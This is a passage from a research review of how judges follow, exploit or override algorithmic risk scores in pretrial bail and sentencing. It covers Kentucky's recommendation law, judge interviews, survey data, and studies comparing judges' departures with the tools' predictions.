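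In field studies, Virginia judges rejected most recommendations for diversion, largely used their own judgment with young offenders, and paid less attention to the tool over time. Commissioners in Dane County disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that Virginia judges' declining attention to the tool should ease lawyers' fears.

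A small average effect is evidence against wholesale deference to the score, but it does not prove that judges were thinking critically. Suppose a commissioner changes one decision in 18 because of the printout. The commissioner might have reflected carefully on a fact they had missed, or might have been tired late in the day and written down the recommendation because that was easiest. The rate of agreement with the recommendation would rise by the same amount either way. The lack of any detectable improvement in errors doesn't settle the question either, because the error rate could stay the same whether commissioners used a weak tool well or a decent tool badly.

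A direct test would be to give judges some scores that are plainly wrong and count how many judges notice. No court could do this with real defendants, but a vignette study could do it with hypothetical cases. The study would need to include scores that are too high and scores that are too low, because a judge who is quick to question a low score may accept a high one without checking it.

The judge's position probably also matters. *Risk Assessment as Policy* contrasts American judges, who override risk tools fairly often, with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers, who almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain people. The article suggests that the officers lacked independence. They work for an agency with its own detention policy, and an officer who releases someone against the recommendation may have to explain it to a supervisor. Virginia's judges, whom the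 legislature appoints for eight-year terms, had no comparable supervisor in the tool's early years, and compliance with the guidelines became a formal part of their reappointment only in 2009. Prison staff in Catalonia, who also work within a hierarchy, rarely change their tool's results. If independence explains the difference, a court that began to penalize judges for departures could, with the same tool, produce the deference that researchers have so far failed to find.

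## Why judges follow or reject a recommendation

Judges have reasons to be cautious about releasing defendants even when nobody supervises them. If a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, the victim, the newspapers and the judge's next election opponent can all blame the judge. But when a harmless defendant stays in jail because he can't pay bail, nobody finds out that he was harmless. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500. He might have come to every hearing if released, but nobody can prove it.

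Judges may also consider their job security when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, note that 29 states elect their trial judges and that nearly all state judges must seek re-election or reappointment. They suggest that a low score might give a judge "political cover" for a lenient decision. If they are right, a recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it adds no new information about the defendant.

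### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976, introduced them separately. Under the version of the score that began in March 2011, a pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points. A pending case was worth seven points, and no other answer was worth more than three. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer described the case by phone to a judge, who decided within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points.

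A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how officers calculated the score. A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), by the economist Alex Albright, examines about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk (scores below 14). About 90 percent of cases fell in that range, but before the law judges had granted such release in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched judges' earlier practice.

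She reasons that if a recommendation only gives judges information, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. But judges should have become more lenient with the people the recommendation covered if it shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature.

Invented numbers can illustrate the blame theory. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of pretrial misconduct, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for releasing someone who misbehaves. The expected blame for releasing this defendant is 0.20 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that half the people given money bail stay in jail, and that the judge suffers 3 units of criticism or regret for each of them. The expected criticism or regret from setting bail is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Since this is less than 2, the judge sets bail.

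Now a law recommends release, and the judge expects only seven units of blame if the defendant commits misconduct, because the legislature will get the rest. The expected blame falls to 0.20 × 7 = 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so the judge releases the defendant. The judge still thinks there is a 20 percent chance of misconduct, but the highest risk the judge will accept has risen from 15 percent (1.5 ÷ 10) to about 21 percent (1.5 ÷ 7). The judge would have released a defendant with a 10 percent risk even without the law, and still sets bail for one with a 40 percent risk.

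The judge in this example defers to the recommendation without trusting the tool. This deference differs from automation bias, and teaching judges about a tool's error rates would do little to reduce it.

A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it faces more blame if the release goes badly. If blame rises from 10 units to 13, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 12 percent. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

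### What changed after June 2011

Albright first compared defendants at low or moderate risk with defendants at high risk, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about 50 percent from the starting rate of 31 percent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points.

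She also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16 percent of people who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

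Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call. The law also required them to include it, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they had not been hearing. To estimate how many, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides.

| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
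| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower cut-off, only the label changes. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it in the same way in both periods, they had been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After correcting for the other 20 percent, the recommendation itself explains an increase in lenient decisions of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent, for defendants near the high-risk cut-off.

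Subtracting this from the overall 50 percent does not give the effect of hearing the risk level, because the 50 percent covers everyone at low or moderate risk, while the 30 to 40 percent covers only those near the cut-off, where judges had been much less lenient to begin with.

The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points also looks more precise than it is. Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law, so the gaps measured for that period are noisy, and the range does not reflect this. The difference of two points at the lower cut-off is not statistically significant. The share of judges already using the levels could have been well below 80 percent or as high as 100 percent.

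Albright also did a simpler and more convincing check, looking at people charged with misdemeanors who had a score of zero, meaning no missed hearings, pending cases or convictions. Before the law, a third of them had been getting money bail. Their rate of release without it then rose from 66 percent by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. New information seems unlikely to explain this change, because judges didn't need a risk tool to see that these people were low-risk.

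### Explanations other than blame

The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which changed who came before a judge. Albright used the Louisville police department's instructions to its officers to identify the affected offenses and excluded them. This removes most of the problem, although officers elsewhere in the state may have read the law differently.

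Even if the recommendation caused the rise, it may have done so for reasons other than shifting blame. Judges tend to think they should do what a statute says, and some may have followed this one out of respect for the legislature. The law also made departures slightly more trouble, since a judge who set money bail for a low-risk defendant now had to give a reason. The reason could be just two words, but even that may have discouraged some departures when judges made the whole decision in a phone call of a few minutes.

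The recommendation may also have given judges information beyond the risk level. Kentucky's judges heard that a defendant was "moderate" risk, but not what share of moderate-risk people missed court or committed new crimes. A judge who had assumed that these people were fairly dangerous might conclude from the law that they were safer. Albright's test assumes that the recommendation gave judges no such information, which is reasonable for people with a score of zero but less so for people with a score of 13.

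Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in judges' incentives. Her direct evidence of blame-shifting is anecdotal, such as a report that after New York's bail reform, judges there routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), whom she cites, provide stronger evidence that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest changed nothing about the next defendant's case, but it reminded the judge of what can follow a release. Comparing Kentucky judges who were about to face voters with judges who had just won an election would test the idea even better.

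Other studies show that recommendations can change decisions, but they don't explain why. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released about half as many people after it removed recommendations to release from its risk tool, though it changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when officials made mistakes in calculating the sentences recommended by guidelines, those mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. Judges could have stayed close to the recommended figures because they wanted protection from blame or because they never checked the calculations.

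### A small increase in releases, and a short one

Kentucky's 2011 law reduced the use of money bail much more than it increased releases from jail. According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study of the law that the share of people released without having to post bail rose early on by 13 percentage points. But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail, with or without paying, rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that this share would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

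Both figures can be right because money bail does not always lead to detention. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 11 of them would have paid it and gone home anyway, the release rate rises by only four percentage points. Those 11 people benefit by keeping their money, but the jail population barely falls.

Judges also kept departing from the recommendation in most cases. The median judge granted release without money bail, as recommended, to 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. A few judges granted it to more than 70 percent, and others almost never did. Even when a recommendation raises lenient decisions by half, judges can still reject it in most cases if such decisions were rare enough before.

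More than half of the early gain in release without bail had disappeared by the start of 2016, and the overall release rate fell below its level before the law. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimates mostly cover the period when the law was new.

The decline is hard to explain with the blame theory, because the law stayed in force and judges could have kept pointing to it. Perhaps they found out that newspapers and voters blamed them anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) gives another explanation in its summary of Stevenson's study, that officials' initial support for the tool waned. If so, some of the early rise came from training and encouragement, and a court that wants judges to keep following its recommendations would have to keep encouraging them to.

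Stevenson traced the wider racial gap in Kentucky largely to judges in rural, mostly white areas, who relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere did. That could have happened even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, but some judges apparently did not. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, cites research which found that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac had hoped that political cover would be especially useful where the public or the media are biased. In Kentucky, judges seem to have used that cover less for Black defendants, who needed it most.

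New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, fell sharply after its reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and that both governors of the period supported bail reform, whereas Kentucky's judges answer to voters. That may have helped, but New Jersey's reform also restricted both money bail and detention, so its judges had fewer ways to be harsh, regardless of their fears.

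### Judges who use scores when it suits them

Court records don't reveal what judges were thinking when they made a decision. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to such hearings there, a high share given how seldom judges agree to interviews. The video interviews averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also spent 50 hours watching bond hearings in the Midwestern county and interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers for background.

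Most of the judges said that scores were useful, and most also doubted them. How they used a score depended on the case and on how much time they had. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he sees a high score, he tries to find out what produced it and decide whether he agrees. But he also described rushing into court unprepared, opening the file to the page with the score, and having no time to read the rest. On those days, he could tell from the score what the prosecutor was likely to ask for, which gave him one less thing to worry about. A judge who scrutinizes some scores may therefore more or less accept others when he is short of time.

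Other judges paid attention only to extreme scores. Judge Williams found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, because she would have expected a middle score for anyone. This is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, but it also means that judges often ignore the score in the cases where they are most uncertain.

Judge Garcia rejected both a high score and a low one. The high score belonged to a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His or her long record had led to a recommendation of maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, which Garcia thought was absurd. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour, all with a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score and had allegedly carried a gun with an extended magazine. While his lawyer was still arguing for release, Garcia interrupted and ordered detention,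 explaining that the charge outweighed the score.

Garcia departed from the recommendations because of facts that the tool left out or handled badly, and judges are supposed to add such facts. It is harder to say whether they do this well. A person who owns an extended magazine may be more dangerous than others with the same score, but Garcia offered no evidence of that beyond her horror of the weapon. New York judges are also most reluctant to release people facing weapons charges, even though these defendants tend to return to court.

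Judge Miller said that a judge who already plans to release someone on recognizance should trust the tool's assessment, because it will be "more accurate than your gut". For other cases, he compared it to the lines on a highway, which a driver sometimes has to cross. A judge who follows this rule consults the score mainly when it is likely to support what the judge already plans to do, so it provides reassurance and occasionally prompts second thoughts, but is seldom the reason for a decision.

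Several judges spoke openly about blame. Judges in the Southern county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Judge Hall said he sometimes used a score "as a justification" for releasing a person whom the victim wanted in jail. At the start of most hearings Esthappan watched, the judge announced that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a few brief reasons. Someone reading only the transcripts would conclude that the tool had guided nearly every decision and that judges had carefully considered every exception.

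Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, to protect themselves and mostly to justify harsh decisions. The selectivity is well supported, since judges described it themselves and Esthappan saw some of it in court. The evidence that they mostly use scores to justify harshness is weaker. Judge Hall used scores to defend releases, and Judge Garcia detained the man with the gun despite his score. Judges also face more criticism for lenient mistakes than for harsh ones, so they need an excuse less when they are harsh. Scores might be most useful to them as an excuse for leniency, as Albright's theory and Kentucky's figures suggest. Esthappan did not measure outcomes and recommends analyzing court transcripts to settle how scores affect decisions.

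Some of judges' apparent trust in a tool may be trust in the pretrial officer who filled in the form. In the interviews, judges in the Southern county were the most skeptical about scores, and they hardly knew the officers who prepared them. Where judges had stronger relationships with the officers, they had fewer doubts.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In Pennsylvania, judges seem to have ignored a sentencing risk tool almost completely. The legislature ordered the tool in 2010, and the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission introduced it in July 2020. It adds points for age, gender, prior convictions, type of offense and juvenile record, for a total of 0 to 18. But judges never see the total. If the person's risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a presentence report. If the risk is in between, it shows "NA".

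Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, 17 percent of the 86 she approached, along with probation officers and current and former Commission staff. She thinks these judges were more interested in risk tools than most. Only two judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Five called it useless or worthless.

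Many of the judges Pruss interviewed did not know what the tool was. One had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another refused to believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training, but the rollout coincided with the start of the pandemic. One judge was attending an online course for judges while talking to Pruss, which suggests that training might not have helped much.

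Judges who did understand the tool had good reasons to disregard it. They had settled habits about presentence reports, and some ordered one after every trial while others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by asking the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer. For a low-risk person who is in jail and facing a short sentence, following the recommendation to order one could mean more time locked up, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

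The design also removed whatever might have influenced a judge. An earlier version showed the risk score and where it fell in the distribution, but the Commission took these out after more than 100 mostly hostile public comments, many of them about racial bias. The remaining message is the same for the lowest-risk and highest-risk offenders, so it gives a judge almost no information. It also offers no protection, because a judge couldn't defend a lenient sentence by citing a suggestion to read more about the defendant.

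Researchers often attribute this kind of resistance to professional pride or fear of monitoring. Angèle Christin studied a court in the South where judges saw risk scores as oversight and effectively ignored them. One judge told Pruss within the first ten seconds of their conversation that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Nine judges said unprompted that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. But most also said that they followed the state's sentencing guidelines and wanted more data, such as evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. Even among the four who strongly supported other risk tools, only one regularly consulted this one.

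The Commission's own analysis supports what Pruss found in her interviews with 15 judges, because the rate at which judges ordered presentence reports did not change as expected after the tool arrived. That support matters because readers might discount the interviews. Pruss discloses that she has taken part in activism against such technology, and she thinks the case for abolishing risk tools should include their failure to do anything. Her wider argument is weaker, because Pennsylvania's judges ignored a vague message attached to a report that many of them did not want. Their behavior is not much of a guide to how judges respond to a clear recommendation to release or detain.

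### What judges tell surveys

Surveys reach more judges than interviews can, but they get shorter answers. *Judging Risk* reports a survey of Virginia judges, which it describes as the first comprehensive survey of judges' attitudes to risk assessment at sentencing. The judges were quite divided, which is consistent with how differently they sentence. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the strictest judges in the state diverted only about 20 percent of low-risk offenders from jail or prison, while the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent.

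Some of those departures don't reflect the judge's opinion of the tool. A judge may accept that a thief is low-risk but have no treatment program or other alternative to incarceration available. But Stevenson and Doleac found low diversion rates even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where alternatives should be easier to find. A judge may also agree with the forecast but give more weight to something else, as Virginia's judges seem to when they are lenient with young defendants.

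Users of the Public Safety Assessment seem much more positive. In 2019 DeMichele and colleagues published a web survey of 171 judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 places that used the tool. Eighty percent of judges said it often or always informed their decisions. Bechtel and colleagues report that more than half also said it had been useful. Esthappan reports that, in the same survey, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations.

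If both answers are accurate, at least 16 percent of the judges usually do what the tool recommends without usually agreeing with its scores. This may be deference, but a judge could also think that a score is a little too high and still consider the recommended terms about right. Since the 171 people included three other professions, the 16 percent may be only a handful of judges. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges for a later study and found that the judges did not fully understand the tool and wanted to know more about defendants' personal circumstances.

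Judges' decisions can differ considerably from what judges say in surveys. Bechtel and colleagues used data from 2017 and 2018 to examine the cases of 8,486 people in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the PSA. Judges' decisions to release or detain matched the recommendation from pretrial services in only 53 percent of cases. These judges may not have answered the survey, but a rate this low would be surprising if 79 percent of all judges who use the PSA usually follow it.

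The judges also departed from recommendations mostly toward release, which is unusual. Pretrial staff recommended detention for 6,619 people, or 78 percent, and judges released 55 percent of them (3,635 people). Staff recommended release for the other 1,867, and judges detained 19 percent of them. Most American judges who depart from a recommendation choose something harsher. Fear of blame would be expected to push these judges the same way, because they could be blamed for any of the 3,635 releases that went wrong.

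Part of the reason is that the recommendations to detain came from staff rather than the tool. The county's table for the PSA did not include one. Staff also recommended detention for nearly four in five defendants, including 45 percent of those with the lowest possible score for violence, so judges may have stopped treating it as a warning. Judges could not have detained everyone on the list without filling the jail, and a critic would have had difficulty faulting one judge for ignoring advice that the whole court routinely ignored. How much a recommendation protects a judge who follows it, or exposes one who doesn't, probably depends on whether other people take it seriously.

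### Seeing the score after making up one's mind

Nobody has published recordings of judges thinking aloud about a risk score, but a child welfare study comes close. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Randomly chosen teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being placed in care outside the home within two years.

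The caseworkers behaved much like Esthappan's judges. They welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and never questioned them. They found middling scores useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score differed from their judgment, they looked for something wrong with it, such as too much weight on old reports or a parent's drinking. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use anything in the current report. But the caseworkers raised them only when they disliked the score. Eiermann and colleagues found just two decisions that changed because of a score. The scores were high, 16 and 20, and the team became more cautious in both cases.

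These teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, longer than many judges spend on a bail hearing, and unlike some judges, they do not run for election. They still worried about blame, however. One team feared that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score".

Scores had more influence in Northampton County, where Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomized trial with 4,752 child welfare referrals (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Decisions about lower-risk children hardly changed.

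The two counties used different tools for different decisions, so many things could explain the contrast. Timing is a likely one. Teams in Douglas County were instructed to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score, so they had a position to defend by the time they saw it. In Northampton County, supervisors received the score together with the case records. If timing matters as much for judges, asking them to write down a provisional decision before they see a score would protect their independence, but also make them more likely to find reasons to reject a score that is right.

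## Whether judges' departures improve decisions

A judge who looks for reasons to reject a score does no harm if the score is wrong. It is hard to find out how often scores are wrong, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that one of the main gaps in the research is the limited evidence on when departures help.

### Two obstacles

When a judge jails a defendant whom the tool recommended for release, nobody can check that departure against what the defendant would have done if released. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) calls this the selective labels problem, because outcomes ("labels") exist only for the defendants whom judges released.

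A judge may jail a defendant because of something missing from the data, such as a threat he made in court. He would then be more dangerous than released defendants with the same age, charge and record, and researchers who assumed he would have behaved like them would count a good decision as a mistake.

The other obstacle is that judges may have aims besides preventing misconduct. A judge might release a woman who is fairly likely to miss court because nobody else can look after her children. That judge will look like a poor forecaster even if the judge estimated her risk perfectly. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this omitted payoff bias, because the researcher has left out part of what the judge was trying to achieve.

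### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Duty rosters help researchers estimate the missing outcomes. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty that day, so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those released miss court, while a strict judge releases 70 of another 100 and 13 of those released miss court. The strict judge has jailed ten more people and prevented three from missing court.

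A researcher can now pick out the ten people with the highest risk scores from the 80 whom the lenient judge released. The researcher knows how these ten behaved because the judge released them. If five of them missed court, jailing people by score would have prevented five missed appearances instead of three, with the same ten extra detentions.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made this comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final journal version 2018), using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine learning model to predict missed court dates, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. The article calls missed court dates "crime", so its well-known figures on crime in New York mostly concern people who missed court.

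Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more. Instead, they picked their extra detainees from all levels of risk. The second most lenient fifth, for example, could have drawn all of its extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

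Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released missed court. The judges therefore do not appear to have been good at spotting the safe people in this group.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that made every decision by predicted risk. That court could have reduced missed court dates by about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by about 42 percent with no more missed court dates. These estimates are less secure than the comparison of lenient and strict judges because the simulated court releases some people whom the real judges jailed. The researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved from the behavior of similar people whom judges had released. The gains remained large even under fairly extreme assumptions about information that the judges had but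 the data lacked.

Another test suggests that the judges' extra knowledge did not help them much. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to predict the judges' decisions from recorded facts alone. They then released defendants in order, starting with those this "predicted judge" was most likely to release. The predicted judge did much better than the real ones. Something outside the data, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, must have led the real judges to depart from their usual pattern, and on average those departures made their decisions worse.

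This evidence does not directly measure departures from a recommendation, because the New York judges never saw the model. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the city was using an older tool from 2003. The study shows how much a good ranking of defendants might improve on judges' decisions, but not whether judges who receive a ranking do better by sometimes ignoring it.

### Mistakes at the extremes

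Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalyzed the New York data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* to account for judges' other aims. They tested whether any reasonable set of aims could explain a judge's decisions if the judge had predicted risk accurately. One version of the test allowed for a judge who favored young defendants over older ones to any degree and knew any number of unrecorded facts about defendants' risk.

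A judge fails this test by making inconsistent decisions. For example, a judge might release one group of young defendants who often miss court and jail another group of young defendants who would have missed it less often, even under the worst-case assumption about the jailed group. Because both groups are young, a preference for or against young defendants cannot explain the difference.

Of the 25 judges with the most cases, between five and eight failed the test, depending on which preferences the researchers allowed. That is at least 20 percent, and the true share is probably higher because the test is so lenient. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent failed.

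The worst contradictions all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The judges treated the lowest-risk and highest-risk groups too much alike. The researchers could not detect any mistakes in the middle of the range. These findings support Judge Williams's habit of paying attention mainly to extreme scores.

The test can still be unfair to a judge whose aims depend on something the data omit. For example, a judge who favors parents of small children would fail without misjudging anyone's risk if those parents also tend to miss court. It is also less clear that a formula should replace these judges than that they made mistakes. A statistical rule improved on their decisions for most values placed on avoiding a needless detention, but for some values it did no better, or did worse, on a worst-case estimate. The data also predate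 New York's bail reform.

### Departures at equal release rates

The most direct evidence on departures comes from judges who were shown a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total.

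The judges also received facts that the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. In one report, the tool recommended release with regular visits to a pretrial officer. But the defendant was homeless, faced a charge of endangering children and was already on release for similar charges, and the officer recommended detention. A report like that gives a judge reason to depart from the tool's recommendation.

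Judges departed from 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended release much more often, judges were harsher than the tool in about ten of every 100 cases and more lenient in about nine. They leaned towards severity much less than New York's judges did in felony cases.

Angelova and colleagues set the tool's cut-off separately for each judge so that the tool released the same share of defendants as the judge did. Without this adjustment, comparing misconduct under the judge and under the tool would confuse skill with leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct among them.

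Suppose 13 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. The tool recommends releasing 80 of the 100, but the judge releases 90. A fair test compares the misconduct rate among the judge's 90 with the rates among the 90 lowest-scoring defendants and among 90 drawn at random.

| How the 90 are chosen | Commit misconduct | Rate among those released |
|---|---|---|
| By the judge | 12 | 13.3% |
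| By the tool, with its cut-off moved | 10 | 11.1% |
| At random, on average | 11.7 | 13.0% |

The judge's ten detentions stopped one of the 13 people who would have committed misconduct. The tool's ten would have stopped three, and ten random detentions would have stopped 1.3 on average. So this judge chose worse than the tool, and slightly worse than chance. If the tool's 90 releases had also included 12 people who would have committed misconduct, the judge would have been no worse than the tool at telling defendants apart, only more lenient than the people who set the cut-off.

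This judge jailed some of the tool's 90, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. Because of the duty roster, though, other judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone who scored below a given level. Those judges' records closely approximate how that whole group behaves. To estimate the full group's behavior, Angelova and colleagues fitted a line to the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent.

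In an earlier version of their paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the tool at the same release rates. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than random selection. The researchers report the same 90 and 10 percent in the later version, which a journal published online in 2025.

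The shares of judges are less certain than the average effect. The 69 percent figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 percent to nearly all. The share that beat the tool could be one judge in five or close to none. The results for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which ones beat the tool, so a court could not use the study to decide whom to trust with departures.

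Many judges did worse than chance even though they followed the tool in 82 percent of cases and the tool was better than chance. They must have lost that advantage through their choices of whom to jail or release against its advice. But the tool's advantage was small. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the city released everyone. Jailing the riskiest 15.5 percent by score would lower the rate among the rest to only 13.8 percent. So the tool's advantage over chance accounts for less than one point of the 2.4-point gap, and the remainder comes from judges choosing worse than chance.

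Among the defendants whom the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9 percent. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate but increased the total amount of misconduct, since more people would have been free to commit it. By a rough calculation, misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, and 17 more defendants in every 100 would have been released.

These results fit RAND's finding that judges who more often followed recommendations released more people without an increase in reoffending. But they seem to conflict with the results from Dane County, where the PSA's recommendations alone would have done no better than the commissioners. Dane County's harsh table of recommendations may explain the difference, because Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of their city's table by moving the cut-off.

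### What the better judges did

The better judges did not depart from the tool less often than the others, and they departed at similar risk scores. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts the tool used. Experience, politics and law degrees did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but Angelova and colleagues tested several characteristics, so one could easily look important by chance.

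The difference seems to lie in how judges used the facts that the tool left out. Angelova and colleagues repeated the test, this time comparing judges with a model of their own habits. The weaker judges did worse than the model, as judges in New York had, but the better judges outperformed it, so the extra facts helped them.

Weaker judges were harsher than better judges on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Weaker judges also became harsher after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, the drop was ten points for non-white defendants and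 close to zero for white defendants.

Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave less weight to demographic facts, mainly race, when deciding on money bail. They gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford. They also set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

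Some of judges' apparent skill at prediction may therefore be the effect of these conditions. If a judge releases a man with a drug problem on condition that he gets treatment, and he stays out of trouble, the judge may have seen that he was a good risk, or the treatment may have worked. The decision turned out well either way, but only in the first case did the judge forecast better than the tool.

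Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck does not explain the differences between judges. The judges who predicted better than the tool also tended to have smaller racial disparities than the tool among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct.

### How far to trust the comparison

In the mid-Atlantic city, most of the recorded misconduct was a new arrest, and people can be arrested without having committed a crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A judge who knew this and released minority defendants despite their arrest records would be right about crime but might look wrong in the data, because police would keep arresting the people the judge released. This problem would not affect the tool, because its designers used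 arrests to build it and researchers used them to evaluate it.

This objection probably doesn't overturn the result. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, and when they counted only arrests for violent crimes. The weaker judges weren't concentrating on the most harmful offenses either. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

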